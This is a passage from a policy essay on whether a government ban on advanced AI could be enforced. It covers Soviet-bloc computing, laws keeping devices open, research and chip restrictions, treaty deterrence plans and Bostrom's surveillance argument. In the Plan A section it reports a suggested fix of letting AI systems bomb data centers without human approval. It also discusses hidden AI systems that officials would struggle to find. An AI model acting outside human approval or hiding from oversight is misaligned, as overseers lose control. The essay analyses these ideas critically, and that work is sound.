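In Czechoslovakia, the clubs provided much of what companies sold to home computer owners in the West, such as games and magazines. They published newsletters, ran programming contests and kept libraries of copied software. A pirated copy of a new British game could reach Czechoslovak players within a few weeks. František Fuka, a young programmer in Prague, was once offered a copy of his own game from Bratislava six days after he released it. Archives hold at least 222 games that Czechoslovak hobbyists wrote between 1984 and 1990. About half of the surviving games from the 1980s are text adventures, which faced little foreign competition because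 they depended on the Czech language.

A few games carried political messages. On November 17, 1989, riot police in Prague attacked a student demonstration, setting off the protests that ended communist rule. Within days, hobbyists had made a text adventure about filming police brutality, with the slogan "We do not want violence" on its opening screen. Officials had paid little attention to games because, according to Švelch, they did not realize that a game could deliver a message. The game is weak evidence that home computers endangered the regime, because it appeared when crowds were already in the streets. Printers and modems were also hard to get, so most home computer owners could not print text or send it to other computers, the uses that worried the censors most.

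In Poland, Pewex, a chain of state shops that accepted only foreign currency, sold Atari computers. A second shipment sold out within days, and new owners organized a club within a few weeks. *New Media Behind the Iron Curtain*, a study described in New East Digital Archive's *From cassette cinemas to home-made joysticks* (2021), found that the Polish authorities' attempts at control failed to keep up with what people did with the machines.

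### Other causes of the lag

The Soviet Union lagged in computing well before personal computers were available. By the early 1950s it was one of a handful of countries with a working electronic computer, according to Goodman's *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, but its industry could not produce good computers in quantity. In 1967 the leadership adopted a resolution that made imports of foreign computers part of a plan to speed up production. Cappiello, in a University of Maryland thesis, reports that the historian Anne Fitzpatrick calls this the "Make-or-Take" decision.

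The Soviet Union and its allies copied the IBM System/360, a family of American computers announced in 1964, and called their version Ryad. According to The Digital Antiquarian's *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017), the Soviet Union designed the machines and made the central processors, Czechoslovakia made many of the integrated circuits, Hungary made magnetic memories, and Poland made printers and tape readers. Copying IBM gave the bloc a proven design and access to a large stock of American software. But the bloc started several years late with each copy, and copying became harder as chips grew denser.

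The lag began before the copying, though. In an early memorandum, the CIA judged Soviet designs to be at least a generation behind when the new machine, a copy of the 1964 model, was still only planned. The decision to copy was partly a response to the lag and then helped make it permanent.

The experts at the 1986 conference thought the main obstacle was an economic system that gave people little reason to develop or use new technology. A factory manager who installed a computer took a risk and gained little if it worked. Pocket calculators are a useful test of this explanation. The Soviet Union could have supplied its engineers with large numbers of them but made only a few elementary models, and fear of free speech cannot explain that decision because calculators cannot print leaflets.

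Western governments worsened the lag through CoCom, a committee of 17 countries that coordinated restrictions on exports to the communist states. In January 1985 CoCom lifted its embargo on simple 8-bit machines but kept tight controls on more powerful business computers and on equipment for making advanced chips. Its rules also blocked the sale of a complete PC factory. The restrictions on computers comparable to the IBM PC AT, a 1984 office machine, ended on August 15, 1989, according to Compute!'s *PC Glasnost* (1989). Leese (2023) describes the embargo as part of a deliberate American strategy against a rival that bought and stole computer technology instead of creating it.

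After January 1985, the embargo was no longer the reason Soviet families and schools lacked simple computers. The government could have bought hundreds of thousands of 8-bit machines, but it was short of foreign currency, and some Soviet scientists and industrialists argued that imports would stifle the domestic industry. The CIA expected the government to buy only 4,000 to 5,000 for the first school year.

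In a 1990 essay, Lawyer rejected secrecy as an important cause of the lag because Soviet demand for computers far exceeded supply. This is a poor argument, since deliberate restriction would also leave demand unmet. The production plan is better evidence that secrecy was not an important cause. By 1986 the leadership had decided to accept the political risk of more than a million personal computers, but its factories could not make them.

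Soviet-bloc personal computers were mostly meant for schools and workplaces, which the state could watch. The ban on private enterprise mattered more than any rule about computers, because hobbyists could not turn a home-built machine into a company, as Apple's founders did. That ban was political, but it covered shoes and restaurants as well as computers.

### Looser and stricter countries

If restrictions on computers and copying were the main cause of the lag, the more relaxed countries should have done much better. Hungary, the bloc member most open to the West, fits this prediction. By 1989 it had at least 25 times as many computers per person as the Soviet Union. But it also had other advantages, including a more market-oriented economy and easier travel to Austria, where many Hungarians shopped after the government relaxed its passport rules in 1988.

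Poland offers a more direct test, because its rules changed while much else stayed the same. When the government removed the limits on private imports, people brought in large numbers of Ataris, and the street-market price of a computer with a cassette recorder fell to about 120,000 to 130,000 zloty. Atari User attributed the drop to the imports. Pewex was selling the same machines at the time, so the rule change may not explain the whole drop, but the old limits had clearly raised prices for ordinary buyers.

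Other countries fit less well. Czechoslovakia had one of the more repressive governments in the bloc, yet it had roughly ten times as many home computers per person as the Soviet Union had personal computers of all kinds. Bulgaria, which was no more liberal, became the bloc's main producer of personal computers, according to Radio Prague's interview. Romania was strict and had few computers, but it was also poor, and in the 1980s its government cut imports drastically to repay foreign debt. The typewriter decree reveals much about the regime's thinking, but its effect on computing can't be separated from the effects of poverty and the import cuts.

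Figures from after communism fell also suggest that the restrictions were a secondary cause of the lag. In 1995 Western Europe had 250 personal computers per 1,000 people, according to Statista's *Number of personal computers per capita*. The Czech Republic had about 50, Russia 18 and Romania about 5. By then people in all three countries could buy any computer they could afford, and the embargo on ordinary PCs had been over for six years. Low incomes and weak industries kept the numbers down. The old controls may have had some lasting effect, since a country where few people have used a computer has fewer programmers and less demand. But some countries had many skilled people and lost them for other reasons. In November 1989, The Christian Science Monitor's *Computers Are Freedom's Network* reported that computer scientists trained in the socialist countries were leaving for better-paid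 jobs in Austria and West Germany.

Nobody has separated the economic harm of restricting computers from that of central planning, which is difficult because the same governments imposed both. The 1986 conference came closest to assessing the harm from the restrictions. Its experts predicted that the Soviet leadership could contain the political threat from computers, but only by giving up some of the economic benefits. In the short run that loss was probably small, because even a Soviet family that was free to buy an Agat could not have afforded it. The loss would have grown as computers became cheap enough for ordinary people and essential to more kinds of work, but the Soviet Union collapsed before much of it occurred.

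## Laws and licenses that keep devices open

Several laws in the United States, Europe and Japan protect some of people's freedom to choose what runs on their devices, as do the licenses of much free software. Most of these rules restrain companies that lock devices for commercial reasons. A government imposing an AI ban could change or override many of them.

### Free software licenses

Richard Stallman, who later attacked remote attestation, published the first version of the GNU General Public License (GPL) in 1989. The license lets anyone run, study, change and share a program. Anyone who passes the program on must offer its source code, the readable text it is built from, and grant the next person the same rights.

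Source code is of limited use if the device won't run modified versions. TiVo built its digital video recorders on the Linux kernel and published its changes, as the kernel's license, version 2 of the GPL, required. But the recorders started only software that carried TiVo's signature, so owners could edit the code but couldn't run their versions on the device. Version 3 of the GPL, published in June 2007, requires a company that sells a consumer device with GPLv3 software inside to also supply whatever the owner needs to install a modified version, including any "authorization keys". This requirement doesn't apply if nobody, including the manufacturer, can change the software on the device. Manufacturers may also refuse to support modified devices.

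The rule can affect how companies design locked startup. In 2012 Canonical, which develops Ubuntu Linux, planned to drop the GPLv3 boot loader GRUB 2 because it feared having to reveal its private signing key if a PC maker sold Ubuntu machines on which owners could not turn off secure boot. It returned to GRUB 2 after the Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GPL, explained that the duty would fall on the PC maker.

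The gaps in GPLv3 matter more for an AI ban. Its installation rule covers only consumer products, so it would not prevent a lock on data-center servers. Gaming cards are consumer products, but Nvidia's firmware is proprietary, so the rule does not apply to it. The Linux kernel stayed on GPLv2, partly because its creator, Linus Torvalds, did not want a software license to dictate hardware design. Other companies avoid GPLv3 programs.

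A government order to lock devices would be valid even if it conflicted with GPLv3. Under GPLv3, a company that cannot obey both a court order and the license must stop distributing the software. Manufacturers would then have to replace every GPLv3 program in their products, which would be expensive but possible.

### The ban on breaking digital locks

Copyright law mostly hinders owners who want to change a locked device. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, or supplying tools for doing so. The software in a phone is copyrighted, so an owner who removes the phone's lock may break the law without copying anything. Someone who violates the section willfully and for profit risks up to five years in prison. Authorized police and intelligence work is exempt.

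Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the advice of the Copyright Office, can exempt particular uses. Since 2010 owners have been free to "jailbreak" smartphones, which means removing the limits on the apps they can install. Later rounds added tablets, smart televisions and routers. But the exemptions generally don't cover jailbreaking tools, so a company that sells them still takes a legal risk.

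The exemptions also expire. In 2012 the Librarian ended the one that let people unlock newly bought phones for use with another carrier, and Congress restored it in 2014 after a public petition. The current exemptions run until October 2027. The Copyright Office has already opened the next round, according to Tech Care Association's *Right to Repair in 2026* (2026).

Section 1201 would not protect every lock an AI regulator might want. In 2004 a federal appeals court ruled against the printer maker Lexmark, which had put chips in its toner cartridges so that its printers would reject some refilled ones. The court held that the chips did not control access to the printer's software, because anyone who bought the printer could already read that software. By the same reasoning, the section may not cover a limiter that only slows AI training on a graphics card. A government would probably create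 a new offense rather than rely on section 1201, and an exemption from copyright law would be no defense against it.

### Repair laws

The EU's repair directive, which member states had to apply from July 31, 2026, requires manufacturers to repair certain goods, free or at a reasonable price, even after the legal guarantee ends. The original list includes phones, tablets and washing machines but not laptops or desktop computers. Manufacturers may not use contracts, hardware or software to obstruct repairs unless they have a legitimate and objective reason, such as protecting intellectual property.

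In the United States, Techdirt's *‘Right To Repair’ State Laws Continue To Surge, But Enforcement Remains Nonexistent* (2026) counted eight states with repair laws in August. Tech Care Association also lists new laws in Connecticut and Kansas. The laws cover different products, but those on electronics typically require manufacturers to make parts, tools and manuals available to owners and independent shops.

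Oregon also restricted parts pairing in 2024, and Colorado did so later. Manufacturers pair parts by recording each part's serial number in the device. The device's software can then reject a replacement part or switch off some features, even if the replacement works.

A regulator enforcing an AI ban might also want to use parts pairing. If a graphics card worked only in the computer it was registered with, nobody could build a hidden cluster from secondhand cards. Oregon's law would stop manufacturers from pairing parts in the consumer devices it covers, but Congress could override the law and require pairing.

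Repair laws do not give owners control of the software. A repaired iPhone accepts the same apps as before. The laws could still hinder a lockdown by keeping old machines in use. Suppose that owners scrap a constant share of their machines each year. After t years the fraction still working is

e^(−t/L)

where L is the average lifetime in years. If L is 5, about 14% of the machines sold before a lockdown would still work ten years later. If better repairs raised L to 7, the figure would be 24%. Out of a hundred million gaming cards, that is about ten million more without the new controls. The two extra years are only an illustration, because most of the laws are too new to show how much they lengthen a device's life.

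### Outside apps in Europe and Japan

Sideloading means installing software from outside the device maker's official store. The EU's Digital Markets Act has required the largest platforms to allow it since March 2024. A company the European Commission has designated a "gatekeeper" must let people install other companies' apps and app stores on its operating system and make sure this software works properly. The Act defines a software application as any digital product or service that runs on an operating system, which is broad enough to include a program that trains AI. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

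The duty binds designated companies such as Apple and Google and concerns operating systems, so a chipmaker that locked its graphics cards would not obviously break it. The act also has a security exception, reproduced in Prighter's *Practices of Gatekeepers that limit contestability or are unfair*. A gatekeeper may act against third-party apps that endanger the hardware or operating system if its measures are "strictly necessary and proportionate".

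Apple reviews every app from outside its store before anyone can install it, a process it calls Notarization. After talks with the Commission, Apple (2026) announced new terms in August that took effect on October 1. Apple now charges a 5% commission on digital sales in apps from outside its store, and it lets more organizations, including universities and nonprofits, distribute apps from their own websites. But it kept Notarization, which it describes as a baseline check of basic functions and serious threats. It argues that without this check, a malicious developer on the web could harm users for a long time before anyone noticed.

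The Commission accepted the terms, but *New EU App Store Terms to Comply With DMA* (Tsai, 2026) collects reactions from many unhappy developers. One wanted hobbyists to be able to write a program and send it to friends without paying Apple about $100 a year. Others complained that Apple still decided what could run on an iPhone. *Complaint against Apple Digital Markets Act* (2025), by the free-expression group Article 19, had already argued that Apple's control was neither necessary nor proportionate. Apple, which opposed the rules, challenged them in court and lost in July (Euronews, *Apple loses challenge over EU app store rules*, 2026).

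Apple has sometimes used its notarization review for more than catching malware. In 2024 it refused to notarize UTM SE, an app that imitates a PC and can run other operating systems, then approved it a few weeks later. In 2025 it withdrew approval from iTorrent, a file-sharing app distributed outside its store, citing government sanctions rules. A government could use the same review to suppress an AI app on iPhones, despite Europe's sideloading right.

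Japan's smartphone law, fully in force since December 18, 2025, requires Apple and Google to allow rival app stores, with exceptions for security, privacy and the protection of children. Apple reviews apps from rival stores there too. The EU is still the only place where developers can distribute iPhone apps from their own websites.

These laws restrain governments a little. EU law takes precedence over national law, so a single member state would find it hard to order Apple to close its phones again. But the Commission can exempt a gatekeeper from a duty on grounds of public security, and an AI ban would rest on that kind of claim.

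### Google's registration of Android developers

Android phones have always allowed sideloading, but Google is making it harder. In August 2025 the company announced that developers would have to register with it even if they never used its store. The rule applies to certified devices, which are those sold with Google's apps. Registration normally involves a fee, government identification and evidence that the developer holds the app's signing key.

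Google opened registration to all developers in March 2026. Google's *Android developer verification* (2026) set out the next steps that June, and enforcement began on September 30 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand for apps from seven large stores. *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the worldwide rollout will start with the same stores in January 2027 and extend to every other source over several months. As of early December 2026, most owners can therefore still sideload unregistered apps. Google says registered apps already make up over 99% of installations.

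Once the rules apply everywhere, an app can reach a certified phone in four ways.

| Route | What it requires | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Full registration | The developer's identity, a fee and the app's details | None |
| Hobbyist account | Registration without a fee or government ID | 50 devices |
| "Advanced flow" | A change in the phone's settings and a 24-hour wait | Seven days or indefinite, as the owner chooses |
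| Android Debug Bridge | A developer tool, usually run from a connected computer | No waiting period |

*Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026) describes the advanced flow, in which the owner turns on an option in the developer settings, confirms that nobody is pressuring them, restarts the phone, waits a day and then returns to the settings to finish. The new rules apply to phones running Android 7 (2016) or later.

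In February 2026 more than 40 organizations, including the Tor Project and the email company Proton, signed an open letter against the plan, according to TechRadar's *Proton, Tor, AdGuard among 40+ asking Google*. Software Freedom Conservancy's *SFC signs open letter to Keep Android Open* (2026) objected that requiring developers to give their legal names could endanger them. F-Droid, which distributes thousands of free apps, called the plan an "existential" threat because many of its developers are volunteers who may not want to identify themselves to Google.

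Google's advanced flow lets owners opt out of its block on unregistered apps, though the process is tedious. The campaign site Keep Android Open therefore exaggerates when it warns that there will be "no opt-out". Its stronger objection is that Google controls the opt-out. The flow runs through Google Play Services, which Google updates on its own, so the company could tighten or remove the option without a new version of Android and without asking the owner.

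The Electronic Frontier Foundation is more worried about governments. It argues that officials will use any system that controls which software people can install to block software they dislike, and will demand access to any database of developers. Apple's removal of ICEBlock from its store supports the first claim. A government that banned apps that run certain AI models could ask Google to cancel the apps' registrations and name their developers.

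Google has made concessions, including raising the limit for hobbyist accounts from 20 devices to 50, and it credits developer feedback with helping to shape the program. But an ordinary installation still requires a registered developer.

The rollout also shows how quickly a company can add a control to devices it has already sold. In June Google began automatically installing its registration-checking service on most Android devices, and the checks took effect less than four months later. Such speed is possible only for controls that, unlike Windows 11, need no new hardware.

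### The security case for locked devices

Locked devices do protect people. Google's *Android developer verification* reports over 90 times more malware from sideloaded sources than on Google Play. If that ratio holds per installation and 1% of installations are sideloaded, that 1% accounts for nearly half of all malicious installations. *Cybersecurity at Risk*, from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, argues that opening phones under the Digital Markets Act could weaken their security. It recommends that gatekeepers face no penalties when they restrict apps in response to imminent threats backed by evidence.

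The malware figure does not show how much registration would help. Criminals can register with stolen or borrowed identities, and Keep Android Open points out that Google already scans phones for malicious apps regardless of who wrote them. Registration would still make it harder for a criminal to return under a new name after Google removes their app.

The waiting period has a stronger justification. In a common fraud, a caller posing as a bank employee talks the victim into installing an app that steals money. A 24-hour delay gives the victim time to hang up and ask someone. Warnings work less well because the caller can tell the victim to ignore them.

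A device can check that its software is signed and still leave the final choice of software to its owner. Google's Pixel phones let owners unlock the startup process, install GrapheneOS and lock the phone again. The phone then checks for signatures from GrapheneOS's developers and still resists viruses and thieves. On most PCs, owners can likewise replace the secure boot keys with their own.

An AI ban would have to remove this option, just as it could not allow Schoen's Owner Override. Security is therefore a good argument for signature checks, warnings and delays, but a poor one for a lock that the owner can never open. Those measures could still make such a lock easier to introduce, because once every phone checks a central register before installing an app, a government only needs to have the override removed and the register changed.

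### The right to compute

Unlike the other measures, right-to-compute laws directly limit government action. Montana passed the first in April 2025, when enthusiasm for regulating AI was fading in many American states, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). Under Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025), government actions that restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources, and so infringe on the rights to property and free expression, must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest.

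The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) defines computational resources to include hardware, software, algorithms, cryptography and machine learning, so it covers both laptops and data centers. A restriction must serve a compelling interest of the highest order, and the government must have no less restrictive way to achieve it. Preventing superintelligence would presumably qualify, but a state that wanted to lock home computers would have to show why rules for data centers were not enough. Supporters of a narrow ban would want it to show roughly the same thing.

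The protection has large gaps. It binds only the state of Montana and its local governments, so manufacturers can still lock their devices. The act does not change federal law, so Congress could still impose an AI ban that applies in Montana. It also leaves intellectual property law unchanged, including the ban on breaking digital locks. The act protects only "lawful purposes", so if a statute made certain training runs illegal, the state could argue that the test no longer applied to them. Zhukova (2025), in *Montana Just Guaranteed a Right to Compute*, criticizes the act as vague and notes that it contains no penalties.

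In New Hampshire, supporters proposed a state constitutional amendment under which individuals' right to use computation resources "shall not be infringed". The House rejected it by voice vote on January 7, 2026 (LegiScan, *NH CACR6*, 2026). The amendment would have been much harder to undo than Montana's statute, since changing New Hampshire's constitution takes three-fifths of each chamber and two-thirds of voters.

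The New Hampshire House unanimously passed HB 1124, a bill on the right to compute, according to ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* (2026). The bill went to interim study after reaching the Senate, and Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) lists it as not having become law. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reports similar bills in Ohio and South Dakota and a failed attempt in Idaho.

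Gizmodo also reports the main criticism, that these laws mostly help big companies resist local rules on AI and data centers. Montana's act is nearly identical to a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council, an association of conservative state legislators and businesses. The criticism has some merit, because the act gives the owner of ten thousand servers the same protection as the owner of one laptop. The act also has no penalties, so people would have to enforce it through lawsuits, which companies can afford more easily. However, it expressly lets governments prevent nuisances from data centers, which should preserve some local power over things like noise.

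The law could have a perverse effect on an AI ban. States would have to meet a demanding test before regulating data centers, the easiest places to control AI, but the law would not stop Congress from regulating laptops.

### What a later lockdown would cost

A national government with a legislative majority and a strong motive could overcome all these obstacles. Congress could override the state laws and the copyright exemptions in a single act. The EU would probably need longer, because the Digital Markets Act took about 21 months from proposal to signature and repealing it would involve the same institutions. Using the Act's public security exemption could be quicker. Even a delay of months might matter if frightened legislators wanted to act within weeks.

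The law does more to keep phones open than desktop computers, though desktops matter more to an AI ban. Windows falls under the Digital Markets Act, but PCs are open mainly because customers and companies expect them to be. Microsoft's certification rules for Windows 8 required makers of ordinary PCs to let owners turn off secure boot, but its rules for Windows 10 left the decision to the manufacturer. Most manufacturers still let owners turn it off, but a government might be able to change this by pressuring a few large companies, without repealing any law.

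A government could repeal these laws more easily than it could remove the skills and machines people already have. The GPL's permissions are irrevocable for people who follow its terms, and copies of Linux and its source code exist all over the world. A programmer with an unlocked computer can use that code to build a complete operating system that contains no scanner and sends no reports. A government could forbid people to use such a system, but it would then have to find those who did.

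Open devices also create a public that notices when a company closes them. Volunteers and companies that already distributed Android apps outside Google's store supported the campaign against its plan. iPhone owners outside Europe and Japan mostly have no such suppliers to defend. A government planning a lockdown would therefore meet the most organized resistance on the devices that are still open, and it would have to start with programmers and small software companies, whose ordinary work depends on running unapproved code.

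## Whether a ban could hold without locking down every device

A government could avoid locking down every device if home computers stayed too weak to develop forbidden AI, which it could try to ensure by restricting AI research or the supply of chips. It could also tolerate the AI people developed on their own computers if its own AI stayed well ahead. A third option is to monitor people rather than restrict their computers.

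### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues propose restricting research to keep consumer computers from becoming dangerous, though they call such restrictions "normally a bad idea". They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. By one estimate they cite, the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Inspectors would have little warning of another jump like that.

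The proposed treaty would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict better AI chips and methods for training across scattered computers. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modeling, could continue. An international body would ban some of the restricted research and supervise the rest, and nobody could fund, teach or publish the banned research.

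American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked on banned or related topics, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum. Inspectors could enter a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But the executive council would have to approve each visit by consensus, so the United States and China could presumably each block inspections of their own sites.

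The number of people to watch is fairly small. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, based partly on the contributors listed in papers on major models. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to enforce such rules, including search warrants, sting operations, monitoring software on work computers, and polygraphs. Scientists have not shown that polygraphs are reliable for screening, but Scher thinks even a weak signal could prompt a closer look. Scher guesses that legal penalties and stigma would cut effort on frontier AI research to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative.

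A cut of that size could matter more than any control on devices. In the earlier example, if the compute needed fell threefold each year, a gaming card could complete a run of 10^24 operations in under a year once 5.4 years of progress had passed. If research effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, that progress would take 54 years. Progress would probably slow less than that, because the remaining researchers would pursue the most promising ideas. If the rate of progress fell with the square root of effort, it would take 17 years. But a single jump as large as the transformer would take about 18 years off the longer estimate and nearly 6 off the shorter one.

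Scher expects AI systems to do much, perhaps all, of AI research by the time a treaty takes effect, which would weaken any restriction on human researchers. Anyone can copy such a system, and a small one could run on consumer hardware, where officials would have trouble finding it. But fewer people would object to intensive monitoring of an AI system than of a scientist.

### The objection from free speech

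Critics object that restricting research controls speech instead of machines. This objection has legal force in the United States. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) supports classifying dangerous AI research but concludes that courts would treat classification as a "classic prior restraint", a ban on speech before publication. Courts presume such bans are unconstitutional unless the government shows a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

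The word "immediate" is a serious obstacle to suppressing research. A paper showing how to make training 10% more efficient threatens nobody by itself, but 50 such improvements would together cut the compute needed more than a hundredfold. The government might be able to suppress the recipe for a dangerous model, but not the small improvements that would gradually let people train one on a home computer.

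The legal precedents are mixed. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a license to export an encryption program he had written. A district court accepted that the program was protected speech, but the case never reached the Supreme Court, and Mark and Scher consider the question open. They think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, by contrast, makes some nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside government. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that is constitutional, and in 1979 the government dropped a case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an article about the hydrogen bomb.

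Research rules would not leave home computers entirely alone either, since the police might get a warrant to search a suspect's files.

### How much compute new ideas need

Limits on compute might slow research without censorship, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined how much by studying 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open-weight models of 2024, or in their predecessors. For each improvement, Barnett used the paper that introduced it to estimate the total operations in its experiments and the speed of the hardware.

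Limiting researchers to either eight H100s or the compute that trained GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have ruled out only about half of the 36 improvements. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations, which one RTX 5090 could now perform in about six days. Nine of the improvements needed almost no operations because they produce the same results faster, though some of these still needed many chips for a short test.

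Barnett concludes that compute limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The compute estimates leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, post-training, and methods that companies keep secret, so the true requirements may be higher, although researchers under a limit would also waste less compute.

AI research has required more computing over time, which would make a ban easier to enforce. Among improvements that took substantial computing to develop, the number of operations used grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the median would reach about 10^24 operations by 2028, the most the proposed treaty allows for one training run. Many ideas that work in small tests fail in large ones, so researchers need large tests, which are easier to detect. Still, Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s, so a government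 would have to watch the researchers as well.

### Stopping the supply of chips

Scher and colleagues would let AI chip production continue under monitoring, halt it in any factory that inspectors cannot track, and let the executive council cap yearly output. They suggest banning new AI chips altogether if smuggling proves impossible to prevent.

Some supporters of a ban would dismantle the most advanced chip factories and the lithography machines used in them, compensate the owners, and buy back chips already sold. They argue that consumers would lose little except AI, since phones and laptops have improved only modestly in recent years. They think this would keep governments from having to choose later between mass surveillance and uncontrolled AI.

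Inspectors can distinguish an AI chip from a phone chip by its large amount of fast memory and its specialized arithmetic circuits. A ban on AI chips could therefore exempt phones, but closing the factories that make AI chips would also stop production of many ordinary processors.

A hardware shutdown would do little to keep home computers from becoming dangerous. In the gaming-card example, faster consumer chips shorten the time until that happens from 5.4 years to 4.2, so freezing chip design would delay it by only about 14 months. The rest of the progress comes from better methods, perhaps half of which would survive even a strict compute limit. A shutdown would do more against large secret projects, because they could not replace chips that wore out. But a hidden stock of 100,000 chips would be a bigger advantage if everyone else had stopped.

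### Plan A and the dry-tinder objection

Plan A would instead let compute grow while slowing software progress. It is meant to prevent an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. From about 2030, companies would publish their new algorithms, and the participating countries would decide which were too dangerous to use.

*Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by the research nonprofit Forethought, compares the growing stock of chips to dry wood piled up in a city that is trying to keep out a fire. Using Plan A's own figures, it calculates that compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Plan A estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would therefore be about 25 (5^2) times as fast, and in 2040 about 600 (5^4) times.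 An explosion that would have taken a year could then take about two weeks in 2033, or less than a day in 2040. A country that broke the deal could also start using all the forbidden algorithms at once.

Plan A relies on deterrence to prevent this. The United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada. Forethought doubts that either side could detect a violation in time, or would act if it did. A country that destroyed its rival's data centers would lose its own in return, while the cheating rival might already have copied its improved models elsewhere. Both countries would also have to be willing to destroy each other's chip factories and robots, by then a large part of the economy. Forethought suggests a fix, which is to let AI systems bomb data centers without human approval, but this would add the risk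 of an attack over a false alarm.

Forethought would start by freezing the supply of chips and improving software slowly. Governments could add chips later if they needed them, but would be very reluctant to destroy valuable ones. Forethought admits two drawbacks to this approach. Large models that reason in readable text are probably easier to oversee than small ones that reason in a form nobody can read, and better software is likely to leak to secret projects. Forethought is unsure which order is safer and is sympathetic to Plan A overall.

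Home computers look like a bigger problem if software improves before data centers expand. A hundredfold gain in efficiency would cut a gaming card's 396-year training run to four years, while a hundredfold increase in monitored data centers would leave the card no more capable. Forethought hopes to limit how far efficiency gains leak by favoring methods that work only at large scale and software that runs badly on other hardware. Plan A should slow the discovery of efficient methods, but those that companies find would be published.

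### Staying ahead

Plan A does not try to prevent superintelligence forever. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its authors think people can slow it down but not prevent it. Summarizing an interview with a Plan A author, Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centers that countries could declare, and that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with legal AI development.

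A lead is useful only if it gives defenders enough time. A secret project with a hundredth of the leader's compute and equally good methods would reach the leader's present level in 4.2 years if the compute needed for that level fell threefold each year, and in two years if it fell tenfold.

An entrenched regime could accept this arrangement if it mainly feared being outmatched, since its police and cyber forces would have better AI than any dissident. But better AI would not stop people from using a small model to translate banned books, so a regime that wanted to prevent this would still have to suppress small models.

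A safety coalition would need effective defenses, and Scher and colleagues doubt that these would always exist. Biological weapons may be cheap to use and too hard to defend against. Defenders might eventually fix the flaws in all important software, but AI that can exploit those flaws could arrive first. The coalition also could not protect itself with its own superintelligence unless it knew how to control one, in which case it would have much less reason for a ban.

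Plan A's supporters accept some of this danger in exchange for the lead. According to Rodriguez and Cox, these supporters see a 5 to 20% chance that Plan A or something like it happens. The author Rodriguez and Cox summarize expects a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does.

### Watching people instead of devices

The best-known argument for watching everyone is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed), but the urn may contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

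Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, states cannot reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as 15% of the world's population dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. He does not say whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

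In Bostrom's main example, anyone can build a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A government that learned of this might close every physics department. But students barred from their field would try to guess the reason, someone would publish the secret, and scientists abroad would discover it independently. The example also counts against relying on a ban on AI research. AI researchers are somewhat easier to stop because they need experiments as well as ideas, but the 2025 study suggests that many of those experiments are small.

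Bostrom argues that punishment cannot deter people who do not care about being caught. Halving their number might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10%, because one person with a sufficiently destructive technology is enough to cause a catastrophe. The general remedy would be for police to stop attacks while they are being prepared. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones around the neck. AI watches the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. At $140 a person per year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of its output.

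Bostrom says almost nothing about the downsides, but warns that this doesn't mean they are minor. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* criticizes the proposal, but in a discussion of the essay, its author accepts that Bostrom offers a reason for surveillance, not a final verdict in its favor.

In a blog post titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson writes that nobody has produced data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. He also warns against basing policy on unlikely extremes. His point about data is a fair challenge to the claim of a general trend, though past data would not necessarily reveal a new kind of danger.

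Another essay, *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, objects that few people want a global catastrophe. This objection is weaker for AI than for bombs, because someone who trains a dangerous model may believe it is safe and only want money or recognition. The essay also questions whether technological development has to continue, and a research ban is one attempt to stop part of it.

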